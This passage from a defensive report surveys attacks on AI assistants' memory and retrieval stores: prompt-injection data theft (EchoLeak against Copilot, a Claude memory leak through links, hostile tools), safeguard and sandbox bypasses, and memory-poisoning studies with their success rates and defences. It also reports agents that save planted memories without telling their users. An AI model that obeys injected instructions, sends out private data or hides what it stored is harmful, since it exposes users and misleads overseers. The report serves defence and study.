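Encryption also stops protecting the chosen memories once the client decrypts them and sends them to a language model on someone else's servers. Malware on a user's device can steal the keys stored there, as the OpenClaw theft showed.

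Some processors can protect data while a server searches it by keeping the search program's memory encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's administrators should be unable to read it. These processors can also prove to a client which program is running before the client sends any data. The program itself works on unencrypted data, so search loses no accuracy and avoids the heavy arithmetic of homomorphic encryption. Large cloud companies already rent out such machines. The client still has to trust the chip's maker and the program, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from these chips.

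### An intruder who comes in through the application

The table shows how well each method protects against three kinds of intruder. The entries for noise, stored questions and secret transformations apply when the text itself is stored elsewhere or encrypted separately.

| Protection | Thief of the disk | Hosting company | Intruder using the running application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Kept out | Can read everything | Can read everything the application can |
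| Noise, or questions in place of documents | Hindered | Hindered | The same |
| Secret transformations | Hindered | Hindered, but can see groups and search results | The same |
| Homomorphic search | Kept out | Kept out if it lacks the key | The same |
| Client-held keys | Kept out | Kept out until the client sends text | The same, if the intruder controls the client |
| Protected hardware | Kept out | Mostly kept out | The same |

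Of these protections, vector databases commonly use only encryption at rest, which encrypts data on disk. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* notes that Weaviate, for example, recommends it, but that embeddings remain readable in memory and through normal queries. Milvus encrypts data on disk and in transit, but it also returns readable embeddings to anyone whose query it accepts.

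Encryption at rest is designed to work this way, because a running database needs the key to read its own records and answer queries. In the Lilli case, even if the disk was encrypted, the database would have decrypted the records before returning them to the intruder, just as it did for a consultant's search. The 302.ai files were in Microsoft's Azure storage, which encrypts files by default but decrypts them for anyone allowed to read them, and the container's settings allowed everyone.

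Encrypting each employee's records with a separate key would limit the damage only if the application could not fetch all the keys itself, and an application that serves every employee from one account can usually fetch them all.

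## Drawing stored data out through the assistant itself

An assistant finds stored text and passes it on, so an attacker can sometimes get that text without direct access to the database. The attacker may be someone allowed to ask the assistant questions, who gets back material that other people stored. An attacker with no access at all may instead use indirect prompt injection, in which instructions in an email or web page make the assistant fetch its own user's data and send it out.

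### Getting other people's records by asking

Some assistants keep one memory store for all users. An agent that queries a hospital database, for example, may save each request along with the solution that worked. When a similar request arrives, the software adds the saved requests and solutions to the model's context as examples. Those requests may mention another user's patient, and the model can repeat them to whoever is asking.

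*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) reports tests of one such attack, MEXTRA, on two agents. One answers clinicians' questions about health records, and the other shops in a simulated online store. Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had 200 past requests in memory. The attacker could only type questions, like any other user, and knew only roughly what each agent did. Thirty questions extracted 50 different requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

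The models disclosed nearly all the records fetched for them. The health agent's software fetched four records per question, so thirty questions could have fetched 120 different ones. They fetched only 55, because similar questions often fetched the same records, and the attacker received 50 of them.

The same overlap explains why a bigger store lost more records but a smaller share of them. The table shows the results of thirty questions at four store sizes.

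| Requests in the store | Taken from the health agent | Share | Taken from the shopping agent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 62% | 18 | 36% |
| 100 | 43 | 43% | 24 | 24% |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 26 | 13% |
| 500 | 59 | 12% | 34 | 7% |

Asking more questions kept producing new records. After fifty questions, the attacker had more than 30% of a 200-request store if the agent matched requests by spelling, as the health agent did, and more than 10% if it matched them by meaning, using embeddings. Switching the health agent to embeddings cut the number of requests it leaked over thirty questions from 50 to 20 with one encoder and 27 with another. But embeddings gave less protection against an attacker who had worked out how the search ranked records. That attacker's fifty questions made the shopping agent fetch 84 different requests instead of 35, although many of the extra ones never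 reached the attacker.

Llama 3 70B leaked only 17 requests from the shopping agent, probably because it was a weaker model overall. It completed just 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, compared with about 40% for the GPT models.

The stored requests in the MEXTRA study came from research datasets, and the paper notes that giving each user a separate store would limit what an attacker could reach. ChatGPT and Claude already tie memories to one account, so a stranger's question cannot retrieve them. A company's retrieval index is harder to divide because employees share it on purpose, so its protection depends on checking permissions at each search.

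A questioner can also learn whether a particular item is in the store without seeing its text. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in systems that retrieve documents, calls this membership inference and distinguishes it from data extraction, which recovers stored text. In a cancer clinic's index, the fact that someone has a record may itself be sensitive. The review also found that few of the papers specify exactly which kind of leak their defence is meant to stop, and that researchers have proposed many more protections than they have developed to maturity.

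### Three conditions for theft by hidden instructions

An outsider who cannot question someone's assistant can still write something that it will read. Stealing data this way requires the assistant to have three things at once: access to private data, such as memories or mail; exposure to content that an attacker can influence, such as a web page, an incoming email or a reply from an outside service; and a way to send information to a place where the attacker can collect it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

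An assistant may pass on private facts by opening a link or loading an image, even when it appears only to be reading. The request sends the address of the page or image to the server that hosts it, and that address can contain text, including private facts. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request.

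Suppose the traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels in Singapore. The assistant's memory holds the trip dates and the traveller's home address, one of the hotel pages contains hidden instructions, and the assistant can open any web address. The page's owner could learn when the traveller's home will be empty, while the traveller reads a sensible comparison of hotels. The theft needs all three conditions, because the memory supplies the data, the hidden instructions cause the assistant to send it, and web access lets it reach the page's owner. If the assistant couldn't contact outside servers, it might still give a bad answer, but the page's owner would learn nothing.

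Removing any one condition prevents the theft, but each is also a large part of what makes an assistant useful. People want it to know about them, read the web and their mail, and act on their behalf.

### An email to a company's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on the user's mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and Teams chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reported that an outsider could steal data from it by sending the user an email containing instructions for Copilot. The user didn't need to open the email or click on anything. If they later asked Copilot a question and its search picked up the email, the instructions could make Copilot send data to the attacker. A later case study, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, stresses that the attacker needed no login.

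The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from mail and files. It could not copy the whole index, and what it could steal depended on what the employee asked. A question about a takeover, for example, would have exposed the takeover papers.

Ravia, who worked on the attack at the security company Aim Security, calls the underlying fault a scope violation. An email from outside a company should not influence how software uses the company's internal data. But Copilot put the email and the internal data into the same context, and the model used its access to the data to carry out the sender's instructions.

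Microsoft had four safeguards. A classifier looked for injected instructions, other software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the web page that displayed the answers could load content only from approved sites. Copilot also named its sources, which might have alerted the user to a strange email. The researchers got past all four. Microsoft can close gaps in the link and site rules one at a time. The classifier is harder to fix, because ordinary work email is full of instructions to the reader.

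Aim's researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published their findings on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to act. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack before the patch.

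Researchers have since found other ways to take data out of Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes flaws that could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time sign-in codes after a single click on a link. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it, as The Next Web notes. A thief could use the sign-in codes to get into other accounts, although they usually expire within minutes. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another set of flaws, CoSnitch, which Microsoft patched on its servers. Microsoft fixed each flaw after researchers reported it, but Copilot still combined private data with outside content, so another flaw could expose the same mail and files.

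### Claude's memory and a hostile website

In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) tested the same weakness in the ordinary Claude chat product. Claude could access private data through its daily memory summary and chat search, and it could also read web pages. All three conditions held without the user turning on any experimental feature.

Anthropic had anticipated this kind of theft and did not let Claude open web addresses it had made up. Claude could open an address if the user had typed it, if a web search had returned it, or if it was a link on a page Claude had already opened. The exception for links left a gap, because attackers choose the links on their own pages.

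Paul's website used that gap to obtain Paul's name, home city and employer during a conversation that looked normal on screen. All three facts are useful for impersonating someone, and a home city is a common answer to a security question. The demonstration showed three short facts leaving one account, which does not establish Paul's broader claim that assistants' memories hold more than most password managers do. But Claude could also search old conversations, so facts outside the summary were at risk too.

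According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally and paid no reward for the report. It fixed the flaw by no longer letting Claude follow links on pages it has opened. As a result, Claude can no longer browse through a site unless the user or a search supplies each address.

### A hostile service among the assistant's tools

Assistants also call outside services, known as tools, for tasks such as checking the weather or making a booking. These requests may include details from memory. For example, a medical booking service might receive the user's health conditions along with the preferred date. The operator of a malicious tool can write text that the assistant reads and receive whatever the assistant sends to the tool. This meets two of the three conditions, and the user's memory store meets the third.

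In *Isolated but Exposed* (July 2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues tested how much data an attacker's tool could take from a user's memory when that memory was properly separated from other users'. They filled one user's store with 200 real conversations between patients and doctors from a public dataset. The user's assistant sometimes called the tool, but the attacker could not access the store directly and did not know its contents in advance.

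The researchers tested three settings. In the first, the assistant called the tool as often as the attacker wanted. In the second, it called the tool only occasionally, but the user continued the same conversation afterwards. In the third, it called the tool once, and the user then asked 200 everyday questions in new conversations. The table shows the share of the 200 records that reached the tool on the researchers' own system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building assistants.

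| How the assistant used the tool | Researchers' system | Dify | Coze |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as the attacker wanted | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Occasionally, with the conversation continuing | 47.0% (after 20 uses) | 46.5% | 67.5% |
| Once, followed by new conversations | 76.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

A single use in the second setting yielded 28 records (14%) in one conversation. A single use in the third setting yielded much more because the hostile instructions stayed in the memory store and took effect again later. SpAIware, a 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT's memory, had already shown the danger of instructions that persist in this way.

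The 80% figure comes from the case most favourable to the attacker, in which the tool is called without limit. Few tools work this way, and even on the researchers' system, only 61.5% of the user's requests in that setting got a proper answer. A user whose assistant failed more than a third of the time might well remove the tool. The 76.5% figure depends on the user's later questions being close in subject to the planted instructions, and it fell to 42% when they were less closely related. The results on Dify and Coze are better evidence about real products, although Gao and colleagues used test accounts and did not try the attack on ChatGPT or Claude.

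If a tool requires users to sign in, its operator may also learn whose memories it is receiving. Gao and colleagues point out that the access token an assistant presents to such a service can identify the user, so the operator could build a profile of each person instead of collecting anonymous medical records.

### What one session could yield

The demonstrations extracted different kinds of data from different stores, so their totals can't be ranked directly. The table lists what an attacker obtained, or could have obtained, in one session or one run of questions.

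| Study | Store | Attacker's opening | What the attacker could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEXTRA | 200 requests from many users | Thirty questions | 50 requests (health) or 26 (shopping) |
| Gao and colleagues | One user's 200 medical conversations | One call to a hostile tool | 28 records |
| Ravia | An employee's mail, files and chats | One email | Anything in Copilot's context at the time |
| Paul | One user's memory and chat history | One visit to a website | Name, home city and employer |

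These amounts are tiny compared with the contents of a stolen database. Even at a generous 100 chunks per session, an attacker would need 36,800 sessions to extract all 3.68 million chunks that CodeWall counted in McKinsey's Lilli.

Size protects a personal memory store much less, because its handful of entries can fit in a single reply. Medical conversations like those in the tool experiment are longer and more numerous, so an attacker would probably need several sessions to collect most of them.

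The small amounts can still be valuable because the assistant's search picks out the relevant material, whereas someone who copies a database must look through millions of chunks for the few that matter. When an employee asks Copilot about a takeover, Copilot retrieves the relevant documents, and an attacker whose email is in the same context could take the most sensitive passage. However, EchoLeak's attacker could not choose the question and might have waited weeks for a useful one.

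A dishonest employee with a legitimate account can choose the question, so they could search a poorly divided index for one project and get the relevant text at once. If the operator records each request under the user's name, the employee also faces a strong deterrent that the sender of an anonymous email does not.

### Filters that look for hostile instructions

The obvious defence is to stop the model from following the attacker's instructions. Gao and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. A rule in the assistant's standing instructions that forbade it to send private data cut the share of records their attack extracted from 80% to 32.5%. Having another model check the tool's replies for hostile instructions cut it only to 54%.

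The same defences worked much better against RAG-Thief, an older extraction method that the researchers had adapted to work through a tool. Its yield fell from 30% to 1.5% with the added rule and to 10% with the checking model. Gao and colleagues had tuned their own attack to get past safety rules written in ordinary language, but RAG-Thief had not been tuned this way. As with noise on embeddings, a defence can seem stronger than it is if it is tested only against attackers who don't expect it.

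Better models may resist more of these attacks. Anthropic's models already ignored Paul's first, crude attempts. But sending another email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can keep trying until one gets past a filter that stops 99% of them.

### Limits on links and outgoing traffic

Fixed rules about where data can go do not depend on the model recognising an attack. Claude's rule about web addresses is an example. Its failure was easier to repair than a classifier's because the rule worked as written and the problem was one exception that was too broad, which Anthropic removed. But a rule protects only against the channels its designers thought of.

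OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the company's version, Safe Url, as a check for cases where an assistant would send a third party something it had learned in the conversation. If the check finds one, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the assistant to find another way. OpenAI applies the check to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that writes long reports from many sources.

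Confirmation works best when the user can see that something is wrong. A traveller who asked for a hotel comparison would probably notice a request to send a home address to an unfamiliar site, but one who asked for a booking expects the assistant to send a name and dates, and may approve the wrong recipient. OpenAI says such prompts are rare, which should help, because people tend to stop reading frequent warnings.

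*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, identifies two remaining gaps. An attacker might still get small amounts of data past the check, and developers elsewhere in OpenAI might build a new feature without knowing they should use the check. The first gap matters more for memory than for a company's files, since a home address or a diagnosis is a small amount of data.

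Some assistants also run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can contact only approved addresses. Attackers can sometimes use one of those addresses to steal data. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude blocked most outgoing traffic but allowed connections to Anthropic's service for developers. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* reports that researchers could use this connection to move a user's past conversations to an attacker's account.

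Rehberger had reported a similar problem earlier. Anthropic first ruled it out of scope as a matter of model safety, then accepted it as a valid security issue on 30 October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. Anthropic's documentation had already warned users that network access could let data out. An approved address is safe only if attackers cannot collect data there, and a large online service may have millions of customers, any of whom could be an attacker. EchoLeak used a similar weakness to get past Microsoft's list of approved sites.

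### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that reached free and paying personal accounts in June 2026, places the strictest published limits on a mainstream assistant. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting aims to block the last stage of a theft, when data leaves. It lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages, so reading a page sends no request to the page's owner. It also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images or downloading files from the web.

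Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode. It removes features completely where OpenAI cannot make them safe enough, so an attacker who fools the model still cannot use many of the ways to get data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says most users do not need it. Most users probably would not want it either, because it disables much of what they use an assistant for.

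Lockdown Mode leaves several channels open. On personal accounts, it blocks connected apps from live access and from making changes where these conflict with its protections. On company-managed accounts, administrators decide which apps stay available, and OpenAI warns them against letting an app make changes that outsiders might see. Even a read-only app can supply sensitive data that is then stolen through another channel. Lockdown Mode does not limit network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and a user can turn the setting off for a single chat. OpenAI says the setting cannot guarantee that no data will leave, because people may find new techniques or unforeseen combinations of features.

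Gao and colleagues propose limiting the private data that each tool can cause an assistant to retrieve. The operator would classify memories by sensitivity and give a weather service, for instance, access to the user's city but not their medical history. Software outside the model would enforce the limit, so a hostile instruction could not override it. They did not build or test this design, and it would depend on the operator classifying memories correctly. Most classifiers would treat a home city, which Paul's website obtained, as harmless.

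Lockdown Mode leaves memory on and does not stop hostile instructions from reaching the model. A stored web page or an uploaded file can still change what ChatGPT writes, even if no data leaves the account.

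## Planting false memories and documents

Hostile text that an assistant saves can affect later conversations, as it did in the experiment with a hostile tool. Security researchers use the term "memory poisoning" for planting false or hostile entries in a memory store or retrieval index.

A planted memory can keep working after the user has deleted the email that carried it, whereas EchoLeak worked only while the hostile email was in the mailbox and Copilot's search could find it. Suppose the traveller's assistant reads a message and saves a false address for the company's travel desk. Weeks later the traveller asks it to send the desk a passport scan, and the scan goes to the attacker. Nothing in the later conversation looks hostile, because the request came from the user and the address came from the assistant's own memory. Without memory, the message could have misdirected only what the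 assistant was sending at the time.

Poisoning can also change the advice an assistant gives. If an attacker plants an entry praising a supplier, the user may mistake the resulting recommendation for the assistant's own judgement.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

A planted entry does harm only if the software writes it to the store, the software retrieves it for a later task, and the model acts on it. The chance that all three happen in a given task is a product:

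P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, once written) × P(acted on, once retrieved)

Invented rates of 90%, 50% and 40% give 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, or 18%. Halving any one rate halves the result, so a defender can work on whichever event is easiest to prevent.

But memory gives the attacker repeated chances. Once the entry is stored, each task in this example has a 20% chance of going wrong (0.5 × 0.4). If the tasks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten goes wrong is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 80%, where 0.9 is the chance that the entry is stored. At one task a day, the assistant will probably act on the entry within two weeks.

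Published figures often cover only one of the events an attack requires. If attackers can write entries 98% of the time, the attack can cause harm at most 98% of the time, but the actual rate may be lower.

### From a spyware demonstration to advertising

In May 2024, researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes Rehberger's follow-up attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. After the user opened one hostile page or document, the planted memory made ChatGPT send every later message and reply, including those in new chats, to Rehberger's server.

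The app leaked the data by loading images from outside servers. OpenAI had restricted this channel on the web version in December 2023, but the Mac app launched without an effective restriction. OpenAI closed the channel there in September 2024. The fix stopped planted memories from sending data out this way, but web pages and documents could still plant them.

The security company Radware later got a similar result with a shared file. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes instructions that ChatGPT saved to memory and then carried out before answering each question, leaking data every time.

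The best evidence of memory poisoning outside laboratories concerns advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes 50 different attempts by 31 companies, found in 60 days of links in email traffic. The companies worked in health, finance, law and other fields, and one sold security products. Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button could give the reader a summary, but the request it sent also tried to make the assistant favour the company in future conversations.

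Microsoft did not measure how many attempts worked. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot no longer occurs. The findings therefore show that ordinary businesses try this, and that free tools make it cheap to try. A criminal could use the same method to plant an entry that redirects data, though Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among the 31.

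### One email to a personal agent

Personal agents such as OpenClaw have both a memory store and access to the user's mail, so anyone who knows the user's address can send text to the agent. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single email can plant a false memory. The attacker has no access to the agent, does not know which model it uses or what it remembers, and gets only one try. The attack, MemGhost, counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, writes nothing in its reply that would alert the user, and acts on the memory in a new session.

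The researchers ran 56 test cases. With GPT-5.4 as the model in OpenClaw, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the agent checked the inbox on a schedule and in 75.0% when the user asked it to check. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. The attack still succeeded in 85.7% of scheduled checks when the agent's memory was switched from text files to a vector database.

Zhang and colleagues also tried seven other attack methods, and none succeeded even once against Sonnet 4.6, so the model would have appeared immune if they had tested only those.

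Two assumptions favour the attacker. Each test starts with the email already in the inbox, so the rates do not account for emails that a spam filter would have stopped. The researchers also assume that users rarely look at what the agent has stored.

### Which entries models save and use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three events separately in *Hidden in Memory*. They made 700 pairs of a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of program code, and a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. In 500 pairs, the memory would change how the assistant talks to the user or what it believes about them. In the other 200, it would change what an agent does, such as how it handles files. The attacker could alter the document but could not see or edit the memory store.

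The table shows how often each model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory. It also shows how often each model acted on such a memory in a later task on a related subject, once the memory was in its context.

| Model | Saved: conversation goals | Saved: agent goals | Acted on: related conversations | Acted on: related agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
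| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved few of the false memories meant to influence an agent's actions but almost two thirds of those meant to influence conversation. Its resistance seems to come partly from the model and partly from the software around it. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

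The paper defines its headline range of 60–89% in two ways. The introduction describes it as the rate at which software retrieves planted memories in agent tasks, while the abstract describes it as the rate at which models act on those memories after retrieval. The detailed results support the abstract and show that the range covers only tasks related to the planted memory. On unrelated agent tasks, models acted on the memory 6% to 17% of the time.

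Retrieval depended even more on the task's subject. The software retrieved the planted memory in 90% to 98% of related tasks but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. It would therefore usually retrieve a false travel-desk address when the traveller writes to the travel desk, but seldom at other times.

Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.4 on related agent tasks gives 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83, or about 79%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the product is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated combined rates of 3.0% to 66.0% across the six models, so the simple product is too high for GPT-5.4. This is probably because they measured writing on all 200 agent goals and the later events on a smaller sample. Claude's low figure comes almost entirely from how rarely it wrote the planted memories, since it acted on most of those that reached its context.

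Memory entries meant to send data out were among the harder ones to plant. Models more readily saved entries that promoted a product or sabotaged a task.

The researchers then tried 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the real products are vulnerable but doesn't show how often a new attack would work.

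### How the design of the memory changes the outcome

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model with different memory systems. An agent did a series of ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, each in a new conversation. The researchers added one hostile text to something the agent read during the first task and did not interfere again. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna after the researchers tuned the text to each memory system.

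| Memory system | Entry written | Later tasks in which the software retrieved it | Acted on, once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

The retrieval column includes series in which the software never wrote the entry, so the share of tasks affected is the product of the two columns before it. For Letta, 0.72 × 0.64 is 0.46. Graphiti stored at least part of the hostile text every time but had the fewest affected tasks, because its search returns short facts about how things are related and often leaves out the original text.

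Unlike those in the invented example, the tasks in a series were not independent. The attack affected 46% of Letta's later tasks, but about half of its series had no affected tasks. Letta includes a small core memory in every conversation, so an entry that got into the core could act repeatedly, while other entries had little effect.

Planted entries also multiplied. When the agent acted on one, the software could save a record of the session, and that record repeated the hostile instruction. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of the tasks in which the software retrieved planted material involved copies made after the first session.

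Existing entries in memory gave some protection. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before a series that mixed all four kinds of task. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. With Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of series. A new account is probably easier to poison than an old one, because a false entry in an old account must compete with many genuine ones.

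*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with another personal agent, Hermes, using 3,240 test cases. Both agents ran GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agent | Entry written | Later behaviour changed, once written | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% | About 6% |
| Hermes | 66.7% | 64.7% | About 43% |

Hermes saves information more freely than OpenClaw and loads its stored memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Hermes's design helps it remember what its user told it, but also helps an attacker. OpenClaw's low rate here doesn't contradict the MemGhost results, because the two studies used different models and attacks, and an agent's resistance depends on both.

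### Poisoning a shared index

A false document in a company's index can mislead every employee who asks about its subject. Outsiders can often plant one by email. An intruder with write access to the database can do so even more easily. CodeWall said its agent had that access in Lilli's case.

A false document normally comes up only in answer to questions on its own subject. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* describes a "black-hole" attack without this limit. The attacker plants entries whose embeddings lie close to many others, so that searches return them whatever users ask, and does not need to know the questions in advance. Planted entries made up about 1% of the database and appeared in roughly 80% of the top-ten results. In the worst case, the attack affected 94.4% of queries.

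An attacker would have to plant about 36,800 entries to make up one per cent of an index the size of Lilli's. The attacker must also choose the embeddings stored with those entries. Someone who only emails an indexed address can't do that, because the company's own encoder computes the embeddings. Developers who download ready-made collections of text with the embeddings included are likelier victims.

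The researchers tried two kinds of defence. Adjusting the search so that no entry comes up too often either made results much less accurate or gave little protection. Software that looked for suspicious embeddings worked against only some versions of the attack. An operator who discards downloaded embeddings and computes new ones from the text would probably avoid the problem, but would have to run the encoder over the whole collection.

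### Filters on what the software writes

The simplest filter is an instruction telling the model not to form memories from outside documents. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a plain instruction barely protected GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false memories aimed at conversation. An instruction that software had refined over many trials cut the rate to 1.2%, and the model still saved what users directly asked it to remember. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, GPT-5.5's rate rose to 15.2%, and Kimi-K2.6's rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

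Another option is to scan incoming text with a program that detects prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four of these on the attacks they had used against OpenClaw and Hermes. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the hostile texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The worst, DataFilter, caught 23% of the hostile texts and wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones, enough false alarms to make an assistant almost unusable. Retraining or adapting the programs for memory poisoning helped little.

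All four caught fewer attacks when the hostile text read like an ordinary fact. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 84% on texts with recognisable signs of an attack to 43% on texts without them. A false travel-desk address contains no instruction for a scanner to detect, and it looks the same as a genuine message about a new address.

A filter can instead judge each proposed memory by whether it fits what the store already holds. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other defences on 1,227 cases with ten models. Some attacks planted a single false entry, some planted several entries that each looked harmless and misled the model only in combination, and some planted one entry that had no effect until a particular situation arose. The table shows how often the planted material changed the model's answer. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary questions with nothing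 planted.

| Defence | Single entry | Several entries combined | Entry that waits | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Giving less weight to unreliable sources in search | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Checking consistency before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Both, with a filter for unusual entries | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

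The consistency check almost completely stopped single false entries and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It did worse against the other two kinds because it examines one entry at a time, before any harm is visible. Another filter, which rejected text that a language model assigned low probability, cut ordinary accuracy to 61.3% and stopped hardly any attacks.

### Labels that record the source

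Software can also record where each entry came from, such as the user's own message, a colleague's email or a web page, and trust it accordingly. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes AM-Sentry, a defence based partly on this idea. A model scores each entry before saving it, on criteria that include its source, its potential for harm and whether it contradicts other memories. Another check can reject an entry before the agent uses it.

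Without AM-Sentry, agents stored about 98% of the entries planted through emails and calendar invitations, and those entries changed later behaviour about 60% of the time. The strictest filter cut the share stored to an average of 15% with three of the four models, but only to 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the check before use cut the attack's overall success rate to below 12% with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama. Question-answering scores mostly fell by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they fell further for agents running Llama.

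Torres and colleagues did not test AM-Sentry against an attacker who knew about it, and they chose its scoring weights by intuition. AM-Sentry gives internal contacts a trust score of 0.8, compared with 1 for the user and 0 for an untrusted outsider, so an attacker who has taken over a colleague's mailbox would start with the colleague's score.

Labels are also easy to lose. When an agent condenses a long conversation into a summary, it mixes what the user said with text from web pages, and Dash and colleagues found that the instructions for writing such summaries typically don't require the model to distinguish the two. An assistant that saved nothing from outside sources would avoid this problem, but it would also forget things people want it to remember, such as a hotel booking that arrived by email.

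### What users can catch

Microsoft advises people to review their stored memories, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory after clicking a suspicious link. This makes the assistant less useful only if the user deletes a genuine memory. It depends on users checking their memories and on the product showing them everything, which ChatGPT's memory summary is not guaranteed to do.

Asking the agent to report what it has checked and done also helps. Zhang and colleagues repeated the MemGhost attack with a user who asked for such a report.

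| Agent and model | False memory written | Written, not disclosed and later acted on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.9% | 23.2% |

The attack fully succeeded far less often against the GPT-5.4 agents because they told the user about the new memory. They had still written it, so the user had to understand the report and delete the entry. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the fewest false memories but usually failed to mention those it wrote. When the agent checks the inbox on a schedule, no user is there asking it a question. If the memory software itself notified the user at each save, the notice would not depend on the model's account of what it had done, although users might stop reading daily notices.

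### Undoing the damage

If filters and users miss a planted entry, the operator can try to return the store to its earlier state. Gao and colleagues came closest to testing this. In cases where planted material had changed the answer, they removed it from the retrieved results and asked the same question again. The model returned to the correct answer in 96% of cases with a single false entry, 89% with several entries and 92% with an entry that took effect later. Poisoning therefore seems largely reversible, but the researchers knew which entries to remove, and a real user would not.

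Removing only the original entry may also not be enough, given how many copies appeared in the MemoryDojo tests. An operator could restore the whole store from a backup made before the attack, but someone would first have to work out when the attack happened, and the user would lose every genuine memory saved since the backup. If the software carried source records over to every summary and copy, the operator could instead find and delete only the entries that came from a hostile email. Neither method would recover a passport scan that the assistant had already sent.

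## Limiting what each request can reach

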